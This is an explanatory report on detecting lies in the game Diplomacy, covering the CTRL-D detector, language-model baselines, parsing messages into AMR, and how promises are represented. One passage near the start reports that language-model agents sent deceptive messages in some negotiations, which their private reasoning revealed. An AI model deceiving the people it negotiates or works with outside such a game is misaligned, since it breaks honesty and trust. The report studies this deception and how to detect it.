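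*Cooperate to Compete* (2026), which studied a different game, found a similar split. People followed through on agreements less often than language-model agents did, but the agents' private reasoning showed that they had sent deceptive messages in 20 to 31 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. The study could not measure this rate for people because their reasoning was not available.

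The smaller differences in the table are less certain. People broke commitments slightly more often with other people than with Cicero, but a gap of 0.3 percentage points on these counts could easily be chance. By contrast, the players themselves labelled a larger share of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages, or 5.3 per cent) than of their messages to other people (45 messages, or 2.0 per cent). Wongkamjan and colleagues give lower figures, 3.7 and 0.6 per cent, because they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent.

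### CTRL-D: predicting lies before the orders

CTRL-D (short for "counterfactual RL against deception"), the program in *Should I Trust You?*, tries to detect a lie from the offer itself, before the orders come in. It parses the message into an AMR graph, converts that into proposed orders, and estimates how tempting a betrayal would be.

To answer that, Wongkamjan and colleagues use Cicero's value function, which estimates how well a player will do in the rest of the game if everyone gives certain orders now. Let u(recipient) and u(sender) be these estimates for the two players. Inside the brackets, the recipient's orders come first and the sender's second. "Proposed" means the orders in the offer, "own plan" means what the recipient would otherwise do, and "betrayal" means what the sender might do instead of keeping the promise. The three warning signs are:

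```
Bait   = u(recipient)[proposed, proposed] − u(recipient)[own plan, proposed]
Switch = u(recipient)[proposed, proposed] − u(recipient)[proposed, betrayal]
Edge   = u(sender)[proposed, betrayal]    − u(sender)[own plan, betrayal]
```

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting an honest offer. Switch is what the recipient loses if the sender turns out to be lying. Edge is how much more the sender gains from a betrayal when the recipient has accepted the offer.

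In the paper's example, Austria tells Italy that Turkey is about to attack Serbia and asks Italy to support the Austrian unit there. Austria's real aim is Trieste, which Italy holds. Italy's alternative is to attack Vienna.

| Sign | What the program compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy's prospects if it supports Serbia or attacks Vienna, with Austria holding as promised | 0.054 |
| Switch | Italy's prospects if Austria holds or attacks Trieste, with Italy supporting Serbia | 0.102 |
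| Edge | Austria's prospects if Italy supports Serbia or attacks Vienna, with Austria attacking Trieste | 0.011 |

All three are positive, so the offer looks attractive, a betrayal would hurt Italy, and Austria would profit from Italy's trust. Italy would also lose about twice as much from a betrayal as it would gain from an honest deal.

The signs measure opportunity, which players do not always take. In the main test, CTRL-D wrongly flagged only one honest message, in which Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre if Russia kept its Baltic fleet focused on defending Sweden. Germany kept the promise even though it could have gained in the short term by breaking it.

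CTRL-D therefore also uses the text of the message. BERT, an older language model, converts the text into a list of numbers, and a small neural network uses those numbers and the three signs to estimate the probability that the message is a lie.

### Results on 1,000 labelled messages

Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled messages from the collection by Peskov and colleagues. Experts had written the logical forms by hand for 344 of the training messages, and the parser supplied them for another 1,500. The test used 1,000 other messages, 80 of which were lies.

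CTRL-D flagged 20 messages as lies and was right about 19, giving a precision of 0.950 (95 per cent interval 0.76 to 0.99) and a recall of 0.238 (0.16 to 0.34). Players can usually trust its flags, but it misses about three lies in four, although the paper's goal was to maximise recall.

These figures are not comparable with the 0.51 and 0.71 from the broken-commitment check. CTRL-D's task is harder because it isn't given the orders and has to match the senders' own labels, including for lies unrelated to moves.

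Wongkamjan and colleagues say they drew the test sample without further selection, but 8 per cent of its messages are lies, compared with about 5 per cent of the whole collection. A random draw of 1,000 messages would very rarely contain so many lies. This makes little difference to the result. If 5 per cent of the messages were lies and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 0.92.

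### Parser errors and missing logical forms

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 had no logical form, and the parser produced a wrong one for the other 20. In one of the paper's examples of a missed lie, Germany sent a message describing two army moves and promising not to enter the North Sea, and the parser got the orders wrong.

Wongkamjan and colleagues corrected the 20 wrong forms by hand and ran the test again. Recall rose only to 0.300, which is 24 lies out of 80, or five more than before. The misses therefore break down roughly as follows:

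| Reason for the miss | Lies |
|---|---|
| No logical form | 41 |
| Wrong logical form, and CTRL-D caught the lie once it was corrected | 5 |
| Wrong logical form, and CTRL-D still missed the lie once it was corrected | 15 |

Fixing the parser's mistakes would recover about one missed lie in twelve. Coverage is a much bigger problem. Without a proposed order, the program cannot calculate Bait, Switch or Edge, and has only the text to go on. A better parser would probably help with few of these 41 lies, since none fell into the paper's category of lies about moves. CTRL-D also missed 15 lies even with correct forms, which suggests that Cicero's value function doesn't always show why a player would lie.

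Improving the part of the program that reads the text helped more. When Wongkamjan and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same kind, recall rose to 0.413, or 33 lies caught. That is 14 more than the original caught, nearly three times the gain from correcting the logical forms. Precision fell to 0.767, with about ten false alarms instead of one.

The three signs performed poorly without the text. A rule that flagged a message when all three exceeded set thresholds had a precision of 0.140 and a recall of 0.429, and a weighted sum of the signs had a precision of 0.250 and a recall of 0.214. The paper doesn't report results for BERT without the signs, so it is unclear how much the parsing and the value function add to a program that uses only the message text.

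The closest substitute is *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025), which trained a classifier on the same collection using BERT, features such as hedging and pronouns, and basic game information such as the score. The classifier has no parser or value function. Its macro F1, the average of the F-scores for lies and for honest messages, was 0.60. CTRL-D's counts give 0.67 on the same measure. The test sets differ, so this is only weak evidence that the parsed orders help.

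Wongkamjan and colleagues also report a precision of 0.868 and a recall of 0.413 on messages that explicitly propose moves, and conclude that CTRL-D does best on such messages. But a precision of 0.868 requires at least 33 correct flags and 5 false ones, and the original classifier produced only 19 correct flags and 1 false one on all 1,000 messages. Either the test messages or the classifier must have changed, so the figures don't show how much of the low recall comes from messages without proposals.

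### The language-model baselines

For comparison, Wongkamjan and colleagues gave the same task to the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1. The prompt contained the board, the messages and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender. In Direct Judgment, the model decided whether the sender was being deceptive. In Alignment Judgment, it compared each predicted order with the messages, and the program flagged the sender as deceptive if at least as many orders conflicted with the messages as agreed with them.

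| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with logical forms corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Llama, Direct Judgment | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, given Bait, Switch and Edge | 0.081 | 0.575 |
| Llama, Alignment Judgment | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Llama, Alignment Judgment with step-by-step reasoning | 0.094 | 0.288 |
| Recipients' own suspicions | 0.252 | 0.203 |

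Direct Judgment achieved respectable recall by flagging 45.5 per cent of all messages, 412 of them wrongly. Flagging the same number at random would give a precision of about 0.08 and a recall of 0.455, so the model did only a little better than chance. Alignment Judgment flagged far fewer messages but caught only about five lies.

Part of the problem was that Llama relied on Cicero's predicted orders, which are one plausible set among many. A sender who plans something else is not necessarily lying. In one honest message, France offered to support a move from the Tyrrhenian Sea and asked for help in Spain. Cicero had predicted that a French army in Munich would hold. Llama misread the hold as an attack on Germany and concluded that France was contradicting itself.

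Wongkamjan and colleagues tested a single small language model, which their project page says they prompted without training, while CTRL-D was trained on labelled lies from the same collection. Their experiments therefore support a much narrower conclusion than their claim to have proved that language models struggle to detect lies. Newer models are far more capable, and the results provide little evidence of how they would do with the same messages, or with the real orders in place of predicted ones.

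### Meta's larger collection

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran the methods on webDiplomacy data that Meta had given them access to. The full collection has 40,000 games and 13 million messages but no lie labels, so human reviewers checked the flagged messages by comparing the sender's commitments with the sender's final orders.

CTRL-D flagged 1.4 per cent of the messages it processed, and reviewers agreed with 72.7 per cent of the flags they checked. Alignment Judgment had a precision of 0.282. Direct Judgment flagged 41.3 per cent of messages, which is too many to review.

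The drop from 0.950 to 0.727 may not mean that CTRL-D did worse on the new games. The reviewers could confirm only lies that showed up in the orders, so a correct flag on a false excuse or an insincere alliance would have counted against it. The paper also does not report how many flags the reviewers checked, and 8 correct out of 11 would give 0.727.

Nobody checked the messages that CTRL-D did not flag, so its recall on this collection is unknown. If 5 per cent of the messages were lies, as in the labelled games, the flag rate and precision would imply a recall of about 0.20, close to the 0.238 in the smaller test.

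## What the formal representations leave out

Only about a third of the lies in the collection by Peskov and colleagues are clearly about moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted all 842 lies for *Should I Trust You?* and classified 286 as deceptive moves. Most of the others, such as false excuses and offers of friendship, contain nothing that a program could easily compare with an order.

### Sorting the lies

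The sorting used keywords. Each lie went into the first category with a matching word, and the program checked for deceptive moves first.

| Category | Keywords | Lies | Share of 842 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive moves | support, move, attack, retreat, convoy, hold, bounce | 286 | 34.0% |
| Feigning trust or loyalty | trust, friend | 28 | 3.3% |
| False excuse | sorry, busy | 27 | 3.2% |
| Withholding information | no idea, not sure | 24 | 2.9% |
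| Other | none of these | 459 | 54.5% |

The categories add up to 824, and the paper does not account for the remaining 18 lies.

Keywords are a crude way to classify lies. In one game, Germany asked Italy to support a move from Spain to Gascony, and Italy answered, "Consider it done." Italy marked this as a lie, and Germany believed it. The answer is a false promise about an order, but it contains none of the keywords, so it would count as "other". Another lie was classified as withholding information because it began "Not sure what your plan is", although the sender then claimed to be covering Marseilles, Paris and Belgium. Keywords can also match a word used in a different sense. Germany once wondered whether France would rather "move on with their life", which would have counted as a deceptive move if it had been a lie.

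The figure of 286 is therefore a rough guide, and the true number of lies about moves could be much higher. These lies also seem to be the easiest to catch. Peskov and colleagues compared their best lie detector with the recipients on 207 lies. Both caught 10 of the same lies, half of which contained the word "support", which was rare in the rest. Both missed 137. Recipients tended to believe promises of long-term alliances and long apologies, which are harder to write as orders.

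### What is lost from real messages

Each message below comes from a real game. The parses are reconstructions, using the AMR concepts that Wongkamjan and colleagues list for Diplomacy.

| Kind of gap | Message | Closest parse | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang | "Sorry for the stab earlier." | betray-01, with the sender as the traitor | Which move the sender means |
| Named alliance | "I'd like to play as a Central Trio" | ally-01 between Austria, Germany and Italy | Nothing, if the parser knows the name |
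| Idiom | "Ha! Yeah, fat chance." | Italy will not support England into Brest | Nothing, if the parser knows the idiom |
| Sarcasm | "Just as long as it suits you." | Empty graph | The accusation |
| Joke | "Brewing Lagers?" | Empty graph | The friendly tone |
| Hint | "I am worried about a steamroller Russia Turkey alliance" | fear-01, with ally-01 inside it | What France wants Austria to conclude |
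| Trust | "Maine is beautiful! I used to go to scout camp there." | Empty graph | Germany's attempt to win Austria over |
| Alliance | "I'm open to working with you against austria!" | ally-01 between Italy and Turkey, against Austria | What each ally has to do |
| Long negotiation | "Can we also start DMZing our border?" | A demilitarised zone with no provinces | Where the zone is, and whether the other player agreed |

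### Slang and invented names

A game dictionary handles common slang. A parser without one would probably label "stab" as stab-01 instead of betray-01. For "England stabbed Germany", this error makes one of the 11 triples wrong, so the graph would still score 90.9 on SMATCH.

*An Incremental Parser for Abstract Meaning Representation* (2016) criticises SMATCH for reducing different skills to one number, and adds separate scores for some of them. One covers only the concepts, and would make the mistake with stab-01 more visible. Another ignores the numbers that distinguish senses of the same word, so comparing it with ordinary SMATCH would show how often a parser confuses senses, such as lying to someone and lying in a particular place. Wongkamjan and colleagues report neither score for the Diplomacy parser.

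A dictionary can't cover all the names that players invent as they go. In the longest conversation that Peskov and colleagues print, Italy proposes a "Key West" to Germany and adds, "Just thought of the name lol". The name plays on the Key Lepanto, an established opening in which Austria lets Italy into one of its home centres. In *Discourse Structure and Dialogue Acts in Multiparty Dialogue*, Asher, Hunter and colleagues found Catan players improvising too, calling a sheep a "dolly" and writing "I can wheat for clay", with no verb for the trade.

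### How AMR handles idioms

AMR annotators write an idiom as a single concept if the frame dictionary has an entry for it. The Linguistic Data Consortium reports that AMR 3.0 added or improved hundreds of frames, particularly for multi-word phrases, such as read-between-lines-09 and take-with-grain-of-salt-36. An annotator who uses the second frame doesn't need a separate concept for "salt".

A parser has to learn such labels from examples. Nothing in the phrase "a grain of salt" suggests the number 36, so a parser that has never seen the idiom annotated is unlikely to produce the right label. It will probably fall back on the individual words. Italy once told Germany that it had "burned my bridge with England beyond repair", meaning that it had attacked England. A literal parse of the main part would be:

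```
(b / burn-01
   :ARG0 (i / country :name (n1 / name :op1 "Italy"))
   :ARG1 (r / bridge
      :prep-with (e / country :name (n2 / name :op1 "England"))))
```

The graph is well formed, so a format check would not catch the mistake. A Diplomacy annotator would more likely write betray-01, with Italy as the traitor and England as the victim. Replacing idioms with game concepts keeps the vocabulary small, but the idiom, or something close to it, still has to appear in the parser's 5,054 training sentences.

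A misread idiom can also reverse the meaning of a message. Germany told Italy that England was claiming to have Italy's support for a move to Brest, and Italy replied, "Ha! Yeah, fat chance." Because the reply contains "Yeah" and follows a description of an order, a program that treats agreement as commitment could easily record a promise to support England, when Italy was denying that it would.

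### Sarcasm and jokes

Sarcasm is harder to represent than idioms, which have fairly fixed meanings that a dictionary can record. Whether a remark is sarcastic depends on the speaker's attitude, which often doesn't show in the wording. AMR has markers for commands, questions and exclamations, but not for sarcasm. An annotator can record either the literal content or the intended meaning, but neither graph shows that the two differ.

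Even the recipient may not be sure whether a message is sarcastic. Germany had accused Italy of setting it against England, and Italy insisted that it had encouraged them to work together. Germany answered, "Just as long as it suits you," which sounds generous if read literally. Italy asked whether to read it as "angry sarcastic with dagger eyes", and Germany confirmed that there was some sarcasm in it. The two had exchanged more than 100 messages by then. A parser working on one message at a time would have had much less context, and it would not have had Germany's later explanation.

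Jokes also get into the lie labels. When Germany explained an absence with "Brewing Lagers?", Italy chose to take the claim literally and vote it a lie, though it said it didn't think Germany meant to deceive. Later Italy wrote, "You are my favorite." Germany marked this as a lie "because clearly austria is your favorite". A lie detector trained on recipients' suspicions would learn from these labels as if they were serious.

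### Measured results on idioms and sarcasm

Nobody appears to have measured how well a parser or a language model handles slang, idioms or sarcasm in Diplomacy messages. Results on other kinds of text are a rough guide, but they go out of date quickly. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) cites two studies from 2024 in which language models did poorly on idioms in context, and models have improved a great deal since then.

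*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested how well 59 models sorted 1,000 short posts about academic research into five categories, including sarcasm. The best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels on 97 to 99 per cent of posts, but the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 agreed on only 4 per cent of the hard sarcastic ones.

The same small Llama model scored 80.4 on SMATCH, close to the specialised parsers' scores, after Ho trained it to write AMR graphs. Haman tested it without special training, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a good SMATCH score on general English is no evidence that a model can recognise sarcasm.

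The high scores may not carry over to Diplomacy either. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman kept only those on which three leading models agreed on the label. This would tend to remove ambiguous remarks like Germany's. Haman also cites earlier work in which both people and models labelled sarcasm inconsistently.

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives models an idiom in a sentence or a conversation and four possible interpretations, including the figurative and the literal one. A similar test for Diplomacy would not be hard to design, using "stab", "bounce" and "fat chance" in real conversations between players. It would measure understanding separately from the ability to write a graph.

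### Hints, omissions and trust

In one of the games that Peskov and colleagues collected, France told Austria, "I am worried about a steamroller Russia Turkey alliance". France was lying, and Austria believed it. AMR can represent the stated fear quite well, but not France's reason for mentioning it. A lie detector missed the lie when given only this message, but caught it when given the earlier conversation, in which one player had asked whether Austria and Turkey were cooperating.

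An omission gives a program even less to check. Italy asked France for support into the English Channel and did not tell Germany, which found out by asking. When Germany then asked whether the move would otherwise have been a surprise, Italy replied, "Absolutely." Germany considered this a breach of a "general expectation" between them, but a program can't compare orders with an expectation nobody wrote down. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that some top players deceive others without ever saying anything untrue.

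Small talk can matter too. In another game, Germany won Austria's trust partly with an invented story about attending scout camp in Maine. The message's graph would be empty because it mentions no game action, and the truth of the story is unrelated to Germany's orders. But the trust it helped build may have affected how Austria responded to later offers.

### Alliances and agreements over several messages

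The check can miss some deception even when the notation represents the message well. In the alliance talks between Turkey, played by Cicero, and Italy, played by a person, an annotator could record the allies, the enemy and Italy's condition about fleets. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that Italy was deceiving Turkey, but their check could not detect it because an alliance is not an order to a unit.

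To check whether an alliance holds, a program would need a rule for what breaks it, and might have to wait several turns. Italy cannot reach a Turkish home province on the first turn, so its opening orders could look friendly while it planned to betray Turkey. Even an attack on Austria would not show whether Italy was loyal to Turkey, since Italy might want Austrian centres either way. Wongkamjan and colleagues left this problem to a later study, in which players would report on their relationships.

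When France and Germany discuss their border, no single message contains the whole agreement. One player asks, "Can we also start DMZing our border?" The next message is about support for a different move, and in a later one a player promises not to advance beyond Belgium. Neither player names the Ruhr, the province Germany then enters. A program would have to work out which provinces "our border" includes and decide whether the two players have agreed at all.

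The Catan conversations give an idea of how often players respond to something earlier than the last message. Asher and colleagues had annotators link each clause to the part of the conversation it responded to. Linking every clause to the one before it recovered only 51 per cent of the links between different speakers. Catan chat involves several players at once, so private Diplomacy conversations may be easier to follow. The annotators agreed reasonably well on where the links went (kappa was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so people could probably add similar links to Diplomacy messages.

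A plan can also have a purpose that its orders don't reveal. Under the "Key West", Italy would march into Munich in the first autumn with Germany's permission, so that France would think the two were at war. They would then attack France together in the spring. DAIDE can express the key move:

```
PRP (FOR (FAL 1901) (XDO ((ITA AMY TYR) MTO MUN)))
```

This representation is enough to check whether Italy makes the move, but it does not record that the invasion is a pretence. An AMR annotator could add the reason under :purpose. Germany turned down the plan in the message. The message was so long that it crashed an early version of the bot that relayed the players' messages, and it never entered the dataset.

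In the largest deception of that game, Italy convinced each of the other four surviving players in 1907 that it wanted a five-way draw, then attacked and eliminated Austria. DAIDE has a token for a draw, DRW, but players vote for a draw separately from giving orders. A program with access to Italy's votes could have compared them with Italy's messages. The orders alone would have shown the attack, but not that Italy had lied about the draw.

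### Cicero games with only the parsed messages

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested whether messages without a game action helped Cicero to win. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, stopping each after 14 movement turns. In every game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four played in silence. The three senders in a game all followed the same rule, with 60 games for each:

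| Condition | What the three copies could send |
|---|---|
| Natural language | Any message Cicero wrote |
| AMR | Only messages in which the parser found a game action |
| Random | Messages from old games, matched by sender, recipient and year |

Copies limited to parsed messages did best of the three conditions, finishing with an estimated 0.2 more supply centres than copies sending random ones (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9). The choice of country mattered far more, with a difference of 2.8 centres between playing France and playing Russia, in France's favour (2.0 to 3.6).

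The experiment does not show that the parser kept everything that mattered, because unrestricted English did not do significantly better than random messages either. If Cicero gained no measurable benefit from all of its messages, removing some of them would be unlikely to make its play measurably worse. The experiment would be more informative with players who do better when they can talk freely, because removing messages could then measurably reduce their performance.

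The interval is also fairly wide. Seven players share 34 centres, or about 4.9 each, so a gain of 0.9 would be substantial. The parser only decided which messages to let through. The recipient still got the original English, including any jokes or hints, so the games did not test what a message loses when a graph replaces it.

Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed 5 to 10 more games in which people would play against a Cicero limited to messages about game actions. These would show how people respond to such messages, but with so few games, only a very large effect on the results would be detectable.

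### Are messages from language models easier to parse?

There is little evidence on whether the parser handles messages from people and from Cicero equally well. Wongkamjan and colleagues found persuasion attempts in about 8 per cent of messages from both. Their program has to extract a suggested action before it can count an attempt, so it was finding suggestions at about the same rate in both. But this doesn't show that it parsed both equally well. If Cicero made suggestions more often than people did, as its transactional style might suggest, the parser must have missed more of Cicero's.

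Cicero's messages are also a poor guide to those of newer language models, which may contain more unit codes and fewer jokes. This should make them easier to parse, although even a neatly written message can be difficult if it offers a choice of moves or makes a promise with no end date. A direct test would have the same annotators make graphs for human and model messages, then compare a parser's output with those graphs.

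An easier way to start would be to use Cicero's logs to compare the parser's output with the planned orders behind each message. A person would have to read any mismatched message to see whether the parser made an error, since Cicero's messages do not always match its plans.

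## Whether a parsed message is still a promise

A parser can extract the right order from a message without capturing whether the sender was making a promise or only stating a plan. If Germany writes them, "I promise to move to Sweden" and "I'm planning to move to Sweden" both yield F SKA - SWE, but only the first is clearly a promise. The broken-commitment check used by Wongkamjan and colleagues tests only whether the order is among Germany's final orders, so it doesn't distinguish between the two messages.

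### What makes an utterance a promise

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin drew attention to sentences that perform an act instead of describing one. Someone who says "I promise" thereby makes a promise. When such an utterance goes wrong, Austin calls it a misfire if the act is not performed, and an abuse if the act is performed but the speaker is insincere, as in a lying promise.

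Most promises do not contain the word "promise". Austin imagined someone who says "I shall be there" and is then asked whether that was a promise. The speaker could answer that it was, that they only intend to come, or that they only expect to, since the wording fits all three.

John Searle set out conditions for promising in *Speech Acts* (1969). Applied to Germany's move, the main ones are:

- The speaker talks about their own future act. Germany can promise to move its fleet, but can only predict what Russia will do.
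- The listener wants the act done, and the speaker believes this.
- It isn't already obvious that the speaker would do it anyway.
- The speaker intends to do it. For insincere promises, Searle weakened this to taking responsibility for having the intention.
- The speaker means the utterance to create an obligation to do it.

The last condition separates a promise from a statement of intention. A player who only announces a plan can drop it without breaking a promise, although it may be inconsiderate not to tell the other player. An offer creates an obligation only if the other player accepts it.

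A threat fails the second condition because the listener does not want the act. Searle's example is a teacher who "promises" to fail a student for handing in work late. A program that compares messages with orders could easily misread threats. Suppose Germany tells England, "If you enter Sweden, I'll take Norway." England stays out, so Germany leaves Norway alone. A program that dropped the "if" would report a broken commitment.

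Players can make promises in Diplomacy even though the rules say that no agreement binds them. The rule means only that nothing in the game enforces an agreement. Players still apologise for stabs and hold them against each other, which would make little sense if nobody had promised anything.

### Variants of the same move

Here is how an English player would probably take six messages from Germany, assuming that England wants the move:

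| Germany's message | Likely force | If Germany orders something else |
|---|---|---|
| "I promise to move to Sweden" | Promise | Germany has broken its word |
| "I'll move to Sweden" | Promise if England asked for the move, otherwise perhaps a statement of intention | Depends on the conversation |
| "I'm going to try to move to Sweden" | The same as "I'll move", without a guarantee of success | Depends on the conversation |
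| "I'm planning to move to Sweden" | Statement of intention | Germany has changed its plan |
| "I'll move to Sweden, OK?" | Offer | A breach only if England accepted |
| "I could move to Sweden" | Suggestion, or the opening of an offer | Nothing is broken |

"Try" is a weaker hedge in Diplomacy than in ordinary conversation, because trying to move somewhere means ordering the move, and the other players' orders determine whether it succeeds. Germany would keep its word by ordering F SKA - SWE even if the fleet bounced. Since the check compares messages with orders, not results, it can treat "I'll try to move" and "I'll move" alike.

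"I could" means that the move is possible, and Germany might say the same about three other moves in the next sentence. A program that kept the move but dropped "could" would record a commitment that Germany didn't make.

### Agreements and facts in DAIDE

The DAIDE specification is strict about what counts as an agreement. One player proposes an arrangement with PRP (propose) or INS (insist). Every recipient must then send YES to the proposer and to all the other recipients. A player has several ways out, depending on how far the negotiation has got:

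| Stage | Way out | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Some recipients have not yet accepted | CCL, which cancels a proposal or a YES | Nobody's |
| Everyone has accepted | A new agreement that conflicts with the old one, or one using NAR ("no arrangement") | Every party to the new agreement |
| Everyone has accepted | FCT, a statement of fact that overrides the agreement | Nobody's |

A later agreement overrides an earlier one. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden and the two players then settle on Denmark instead, the first agreement no longer applies.

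From level 80, players can also accuse each other of going back on their word. If Germany accepted the move to Sweden and went elsewhere in Spring 1902, England could write:

```
EXP (SPR 1902) (YES (PRP (XDO ((GER FLT SKA) MTO SWE))))
```

This asks Germany to explain its moves given its earlier YES. Germany can reply with SRY to apologize, YES to admit the conflict without explaining it, REJ to deny sending the message, or IDK to claim that the message and the moves do not conflict. According to the specification, an unexplained admission would quite often lead to an insistence on ending the peace.

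None of these tokens fits a one-sided promise well. Suppose Germany assures England that it will move to Sweden and asks for nothing in return. PRP would make this a proposal, and there would be no agreement until England answered. INS is closer in one respect, because a player who receives an INS about the sender's own unit should expect the sender to give that order. But INS also implies that relations will suffer if the recipient objects, which would make Germany's favour sound like a threat.

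That leaves FCT:

```
FCT (XDO ((GER FLT SKA) MTO SWE))
```

This states that Germany will give the order, and it needs no reply, but it no longer expresses an obligation. Russia could send England exactly the same string as a report about Germany. If Germany sent it and later sent another FCT with NOT before the order, the two messages would not show whether Germany had withdrawn a promise or corrected a forecast. England could still use EXP to demand an explanation, since EXP works on any earlier message.

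DAIDE has a token for debts, XOY. XOY (GER) (ENG) means that Germany owes England, and players can use it when one of them wants help now and will return the favour in some way not yet decided. Germany has no direct way to record that it owes England a particular move. The token for opinions, THK, suits a prediction such as "I think Russia will move to Sweden", but DAIDE has no dedicated token for a plan that the sender may still drop.

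### What standard AMR omits

AMR loses the force of a message in a different way. Bonial, Donatelli and colleagues point out in *Dialogue-AMR* (2020) that "I will move forward 10 feet", "I am moving forward 10 feet" and "I moved forward 10 feet" all have the same graph. Standard AMR marks commands and questions but treats everything else as an assertion by default.

Applied to Diplomacy, "I'll move to Sweden" and "I moved to Sweden" would both become:

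```
(m / move-01
   :ARG1 (u / unit
      :mod (g / country :name (n1 / name :op1 "Germany")))
   :ARG2 (w / province :name (n2 / name :op1 "Sweden")))
```

If Germany is only describing last turn's move, a program that treats this graph as a commitment will check this turn's orders for the move and may flag Germany for not repeating it. The Diplomacy annotators could have avoided the problem by leaving the annotations for such reports empty or adding a date, but Wongkamjan and colleagues do not describe a rule for tense.

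AMR keeps the force of a message when the sender puts it into words. "Promise", "plan" and "try" have their own concepts, and "could" becomes possible-01. Of these, only possible-01 appears in Wongkamjan and colleagues' partial list of additions to the Diplomacy vocabulary. But the natural way to make a promise in a hurry is to say "I'll", which the graph does not mark.

### A speech-act layer for AMR

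Bonial and her colleagues developed Dialogue-AMR for dialogue in which people give instructions to robots. A robot must distinguish between commands, questions and information, so the annotator puts the speech act at the root of the graph. The speaker is always :ARG0, the content is :ARG1 and the addressee is :ARG2.

Bonial, Hudson and colleagues (2023), in *Dialogue-AMR Annotation Guidelines*, annotate a robot's "I will turn right 90 degrees" as a promise to its commander. On the same pattern, Germany's "I'll move to Sweden" would be:

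```
(p / promise-SA
   :ARG0 (g / country :name (n1 / name :op1 "Germany"))
   :ARG1 (m / move-01 :completable +
      :ARG1 (u / unit
         :mod g)
      :ARG2 (w / province :name (n2 / name :op1 "Sweden"))
      :time (a / after
         :op1 (n3 / now)))
   :ARG2 (e / country :name (n4 / name :op1 "England")))
```

The original graph remains under :ARG1. The new parts show that Germany is promising something to England and that the move is in the future. For the robot, :completable + means that an instruction is detailed enough to carry out, so "Move forward two feet" gets a plus and "Move forward" gets a minus. Diplomacy annotators could use the same marker to show whether a message and the map together identify a single order.

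Bonial and colleagues define each speech act by what it commits the two parties to. These are the most relevant ones for Diplomacy:

| Speech act | Effect | Robot's example |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The speaker vouches that the plan is feasible and must carry it out | "I will move forward one foot." |
| Offer | The speaker vouches that the plan is feasible, and the addressee must consider it and respond | "I will move forward one foot, ok?" |
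| Open option | The speaker vouches only that the action is feasible | "I can send a picture" |
| Assertion | The speaker is committed to something being the case | "I moved forward one foot" |
| Acceptance | The speaker is committed to a general state of acceptance | "Okay" |

Adding "ok?" to a promise turns it into an offer, and the Diplomacy graphs don't record this kind of distinction. The speech-act categories would need adjusting for the game, though. The robot's "Moving..." asserts that a movement is already under way. No unit moves while Diplomacy players are still talking, so when Austria writes "I'm moving to Brest", it must mean its coming orders.

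The added layer also allows one speech act to contain another. Bonial and colleagues needed this to represent dialogue between people building structures together in Minecraft, who often asked each other for an evaluation ("How's this?"). In Diplomacy, it would help represent second-hand promises. If England reports that Russia promised to leave Sweden, the graph could contain Russia's promise inside England's assertion, and a program would not treat England as having broken a promise if Russia stayed.

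Adding the layer to the 4,466 Diplomacy utterances with game information would take about 75 to 1,100 hours. This estimate assumes the same pace as Bonial and colleagues, who needed between 1 and 15 minutes to convert a standard graph by hand, depending on how complex and unfamiliar the utterance was.

### How well programs recover the speech act

In *Builder, we have done it*, Bonial, Abrams and colleagues (2021) tested a program that converts standard AMR graphs into Dialogue-AMR. On the robot conversations, the program identified every speech act correctly, and its best overall SMATCH score was 83 out of 100, starting from human-made standard graphs. On the Minecraft conversations, its best score was 71, after the team extended the program to cover building.

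The perfect result on speech acts is weak evidence that the same method would work on Diplomacy messages. Bonial and colleagues attribute it to repetitive language and the large number of similar commands and replies. Their classifier also considers only which words an utterance contains, not their order, so "Will you hold London" and "You will hold London" would be identical inputs apart from any punctuation.

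The classifier labels each utterance in isolation, which is a more serious limit for Diplomacy. It would have to give "Sure" the same label after a request, an offer or a joke. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (Bonial, Lukin and colleagues, 2024) handles this with a second layer of annotation that records how each utterance relates to earlier ones. Diplomacy would need both layers, because many of its commitments consist of one player's proposal and another player's "Yes".

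### Degrees of certainty in Uniform Meaning Representation

Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR) is a successor to AMR designed to work across many languages. It adds tense, aspect and modality (how certain something is). An annotator can mark full, partial or neutral support for an event happening or not happening. "I'll move to Sweden", "I'll probably move to Sweden" and "I might move to Sweden" would no longer have the same representation.

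Recording the degree of certainty would help to filter out weak statements, but certainty is not the same as obligation. Germany can be certain that it will lose Kiel next turn without promising to lose it. It can also promise to try to move its fleet to Sweden while doubting that the move will succeed. If Germany writes "Russia will move to Sweden" and "I will move to Sweden", both statements could have the same degree of certainty, although Germany can promise only the second.

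The labels may also vary between corpora. According to *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025), annotators can choose coarser or finer categories for modality and tense to suit the language. The same paper cites work on converting AMR graphs into UMR, which might let researchers reuse the Diplomacy corpus. They would have to recover tense from the English messages, since standard AMR does not record it. *SETUP* (2025) presents a parser from English to UMR, but it works on single sentences, so it would have the same trouble with "Sure".

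### Does agreeing amount to committing?

Wongkamjan and colleagues treat agreeing to a proposal as committing to the proposed action. This works for requests. If England asks Germany to move to Sweden and Germany says "Sure", Germany has committed to the move.

Bonial and colleagues note that accepting a request generally commits the person who accepts, whereas accepting an offer generally commits the person who made the offer. If England offers support and Germany replies "Sure", England is the one who has to provide it.

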